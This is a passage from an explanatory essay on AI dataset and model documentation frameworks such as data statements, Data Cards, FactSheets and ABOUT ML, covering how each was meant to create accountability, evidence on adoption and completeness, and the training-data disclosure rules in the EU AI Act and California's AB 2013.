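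The Partnership on AI expects an organisation's first documents to take far more work than later updates, because staff have to be trained and old assumptions uncovered. Writers can save time by copying from existing documents. In 2018, Bender and Friedman worried that researchers might avoid new datasets because they could copy the statements for old ones. People at Google did make new datasets, but they often started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template. Pushkarna and colleagues, who worked with more than 18 card writers and interviewed ten, found that this made cards easier to complete but also spread errors from one to the next. Writers deleted questions that didn't apply to their data, so anyone who later copied the card never saw those questions, even if they applied to the new dataset.

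Writers also put "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, so a reader can't tell whether a question is irrelevant, the team never looked into it, or the answer is secret. Arnold and colleagues make this ambiguity worse by letting suppliers skip questions that don't apply. In Google's workshops, participants said that known gaps mattered as much to their decisions as known facts, and teams that wrote several cards gradually learned to express uncertainty more precisely. McMillan-Major and Bender tell authors to say explicitly when information is unknown or unavailable. They also suggest a mock interview in which someone from outside the project asks a team member about each heading, since an outsider is more likely to notice when "N/A" means "we don't know".

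## How was documentation meant to create accountability, and has it done so?

Accountability means that someone must explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The Partnership on AI defines it more briefly as "the answerability of actors for outcomes". A document can supply the explanation, but somebody else has to read it and have the power to act, for example by refusing to publish a paper or buy a service. The five frameworks differ in who holds that power.

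### From document to consequence

Bender and Friedman wanted writing data statements to become a professional habit first. They suggested that a body such as the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, set up a working group to write templates, run tutorials and organise mentoring. Conferences would exempt data statements from page limits and eventually require the short form. Nobody would standardise the format until it had been in use for some years. The long form would become compulsory in system documentation and, where appropriate, a condition of certification. Even organisations that never share their data, such as the US National Security Agency, would write data statements for internal use.

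This route was also meant to help people challenge government decisions. In the United States, the government must give people a chance to understand and contest decisions that deprive them of liberty or property. Bender and Friedman argue that people can't do so if the decision relies on an automated system whose data nobody has described. A data statement would only partly solve this problem. Suppose an agency's software misreads a benefit claim written in a regional dialect and rejects it. The data statement might show that the training text contained none of that dialect, which would give the claimant's lawyer a reason to question the software. But it wouldn't explain why the software rejected this claim, and the claimant would still need a tribunal willing to hear the argument.

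The Label gives power to data specialists, who can reject a dataset before building anything with it. Holland and colleagues hoped that specialists who got used to Labels would start questioning datasets that lacked them, so that publishers would face an "expectation of explanation". They suggested that publishers could put a symbol on their websites to show that a Label exists, like the CE mark on products sold in Europe. The CE mark is a manufacturer's claim that a product meets legal requirements, but the Label's symbol would show only that a Label exists, so a very poor dataset could carry it.

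Holland and colleagues also raised the "intriguing, even if distant" possibility that an auditor could examine a Label in place of data that the owner can't disclose. This would probably be difficult. By their own ratings, the pair plots, synthetic records and census comparison reveal a lot about the underlying data. The metadata and provenance modules reveal little, but would tell an auditor little about bias. The owner would also probably have to make the Label, so the auditor would depend on the organisation being audited.

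Reviewers rate each Data Card on five points, one of which is accountability. Pushkarna and colleagues chose the five by sorting 98 concepts that people at Google used to assess datasets and their documentation. A card does well on accountability if it demonstrates "adequate ownership, reflection, reasoning, and systematic decision making" by the people who made the dataset. This at least makes someone responsible for asking for reasons and judging them. But the reviewers worked for the same company as the dataset's makers, and they responded to a weak card by suggesting improvements. Pushkarna and colleagues don't describe any penalty for a "Poor" rating or say that it would delay a dataset's release.

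ABOUT ML starts with documentation inside the organisation, which it treats as both a process and a product. Answering questions at each stage of a team's work gives employees a chance to raise ethical objections, and the written answers let colleagues check later what the team decided. Under the Partnership on AI's plan for a later, public version of the documentation, companies, civil society groups and affected people would agree on what to publish, see whether it gave outsiders the accountability they wanted, and revise it. But the plan's starting point includes "what organizations are willing to share", so a company could refuse to publish the facts that outsiders most need.

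### Can suppliers judge themselves?

FactSheets rely on the market for accountability. Arnold and colleagues proposed that suppliers publish them voluntarily at first, and expected buyers to favour suppliers that did. Peer pressure might then make FactSheets an unofficial requirement, like Energy Star labels on appliances. Arnold and colleagues also hoped to avoid a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and won't pay more for quality, so the good sellers leave. They thought outside certification would probably come only for the highest-stakes services, regulated businesses and the public sector, and compared it to the approved laboratory testing that US law requires for children's products. They warned that compulsory outside checks could hold back a young industry before anyone knows which requirements make products safer.

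Under this plan suppliers would test their own services. Arnold and colleagues argue that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and testing conditions, because they may pick those that make the service look good. They propose three safeguards. First, the industry should codify the tests. Second, it should define each metric so precisely that a customer can repeat the measurement, which would avoid the burden of testing by outsiders. Third, a supplier should be able to add results to a FactSheet but never remove them, and should issue a new version whenever the service changes.

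Codified tests would probably help most, but they hardly existed in 2019. The FactSheets paper notes that developers had no standard way to estimate a service's errors and, as far as its authors knew, no standard test of how well a service handles changes in real-world data. Its template asks suppliers which metrics they used and tells them to "briefly justify" the choice. During the voluntary period, suppliers would therefore choose their own metrics, which the paper says they shouldn't do.

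Precise, repeatable metrics would be worth having in FactSheets because a single competent customer could repeat a supplier's tests and expose a false figure for everyone else. The metrics would do little directly for the customers FactSheets are meant to help, since people who can't evaluate AI services are unlikely to repeat the tests themselves.

The permanent record would stop a supplier from quietly deleting an embarrassing result after publishing it, but it would not reveal a test that the supplier ran and never entered. Arnold and colleagues expect software to record most facts securely during development, which would make selective reporting harder. The supplier would presumably still control what the software records.

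The template also lets suppliers answer "Proprietary" to its opening questions, including what algorithms the service uses. Elsewhere, Arnold and colleagues say that the supplier of an insurance fraud detection system, for example, could keep its algorithm secret but should still name the general type and explain some sample outputs. That seems a fair compromise, but only the supplier decides whether the secrecy is justified.

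A FactSheet could have legal force if the buyer and supplier used it as the basis of a service-level agreement, a contract that sets out the performance the supplier promises. The buyer could then enforce those promises, but a person harmed by the service usually has no contract with the supplier. A supplier can answer "no" to the template's question about whether such people have any "mechanism for redress" and still have a complete FactSheet.

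### Have people adopted the frameworks?

Bender and Friedman imagined a 2022 in which researchers expected every paper on language technology to have a data statement. They also imagined a scenario that warned against making data statements compulsory, in which the ACL proposed the requirement in 2026 and adopted it in 2028, and papers from under-represented regions soon declined. They called the scenarios plausible but "not predictive", so judging them as forecasts would be unfair.

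The ACL took a milder approach. Since 2022, its reviewing system has asked authors to complete a checklist on responsible research. Among other things, it asks whether they documented the languages, subject areas and demographic groups in their data, and whether they reported basic characteristics of the annotators. Authors can answer "no" if they explain why, and they don't have to write a data statement, but some of the questions that Bender and Friedman wanted researchers to answer have become routine. A checklist should be easier than a data statement for researchers with few resources, but it also gives authors less reason to collect information they don't have.

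IBM later built factsheets into watsonx.governance, a product that helps companies keep track of the AI models they develop and use. Under the 2019 proposal, a supplier would answer to its customers, but a company using this software mainly collects facts for its own staff.

After Google released its first Data Card, other organisations adopted similar documents. Pushkarna and colleagues cite the US Defense Department's AI centre and Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. Google employees who came across finished cards also wrote their own without being told to. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no figure for the increase and doesn't check whether the owners of the 22 original cards kept them up to date.

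*Documentation for Better Transparency* (Tanjaya, 2024) summarises three pilots of ABOUT ML, with Biologit, a startup that monitors drug safety; Intuit, a large financial software company; and UN OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. The Partnership on AI then planned to move on to writing guidance for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products depend on. Three pilots are a useful start, but well short of the large body of evidence the Partnership had said it would need before calling anything a best practice.

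### How much do people fill in?

The largest count covers Hugging Face, which gives its users a documentation template called a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. About 58% had a card, but nearly half of those cards were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets were documented this way. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) similarly reports that 71.5% of 6,758 datasets had no card.

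These numbers overstate the problem for most users, because a few datasets account for most downloads. Yang and colleagues found that the documented datasets received 95% of all downloads. They also searched each card for the template's five main section titles and checked for text underneath. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Documentation may attract users, but popular datasets may also attract people willing to document them, and a single count can't show how much each effect contributes.

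Even in the 100 most popular cards, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. Yang and colleagues measured length and headings, and a short warning can still be useful. But 2.1% leaves little room for the kind of detail that made the data statement on hate-speech tweets useful, such as the cooking show and the focus on Islam.

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, looked at fewer datasets in more detail. They chose 25 popular datasets from each of four websites and checked for specific facts, drawn mainly from datasheets and partly from the Label, on the page where people download the data. Very few datasets had more than half of the facts that applied to them. The shares for some of the items were as follows:

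| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| Whether people described in the data consented (datasets about people only) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Pair plots, a probabilistic model or comparisons with "ground truth" (as in the Label) | 0% |

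The last row is a poor result for the Label's 2018 design, since these were the modules meant to reveal hidden patterns. Rondina and colleagues looked only at the download pages, though, so Labels may have been published elsewhere. They also found that a website's form strongly influences what people record. For example, every dataset from Kaggle and OpenML came with basic statistics, while none from Hugging Face did. Adding a compulsory field to a website's form may therefore make documentation more complete than publishing another framework would.

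All these counts use data from 2023 or earlier. The number of datasets on Hugging Face was then doubling about every 18 weeks, so the proportions may have changed considerably.

### Is it accurate, and does it change decisions?

A complete document can still be wrong. Rondina and colleagues recorded only whether information was present, and they describe completeness as a first step towards judging correctness. In all three pilots, participants often said that keeping documentation up to date was a problem. A member of the Biologit team said that nobody had defined what should trigger an update, so staff often wrote documents long after a release. At Intuit, the team had trouble getting information from the people responsible for data and models. Participants in every pilot rated the time required as high and the financial cost as low, which suggests that better software alone would not solve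 the problem.

UN OCHA came closest to a full system of accountability. Humanitarian groups voluntarily submit models that predict crises, along with a model card and other documents, and volunteer experts review the technical quality and ethics. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) identifies weaknesses at each step. Groups may leave out facts that make them look bad, reviewers see little beyond what the groups submit, and nobody has to make the changes reviewers recommend. Reviewers often don't learn whether their advice had any effect. In a survey during the pilot, only about half of the four respondents thought the current documentation work helped them consider fairness and bias.

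The Partnership on AI's report on this pilot also contains the kind of error the Partnership was trying to prevent. It describes UN OCHA, which has more than a thousand staff, as a six-person "startup preparing a product launch", probably because the passage was left over from the report on Biologit.

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 papers with evidence from practice. It identified four ways documentation could improve decisions: informing people about risks, helping teams work together, prompting ethical discussion and encouraging better working practices. It also found common obstacles, including too little time and reward for writing documents, poor communication between teams, and employees who notice an ethical problem but can't do much about it. Winecoff and Bogen chose papers for their relevance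 and did not try to cover the whole field, so the review doesn't show how often documentation succeeds or fails. But employees' limited power to act is a serious obstacle for ABOUT ML, which relies on them to raise objections.

### What does the law now require?

Laws now require some developers to disclose information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the European Commission. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining companies in August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post information about their training data online.

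Neither law adopts any of the five frameworks, but much of the California list overlaps with datasheets and Data Cards. It covers where the data came from, how it serves the system's purpose, when the developer collected it, how they cleaned it and whether it includes personal information. Developers must also state what types of labels the data has, but not who assigned them or whose language the data contains, which are the two central subjects of a Data Statement.

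The AI Act also uses declarations of conformity, which EU product law relied on long before IBM proposed FactSheets. The provider of a high-risk system must sign one, often after doing its own assessment of the system. Unlike a FactSheet, the declaration is legally required, and a regulator can demand the technical documents behind it. The training-data rules require less. California requires only a "high-level summary", so a regulator might struggle to show that a vague one breaks the law.
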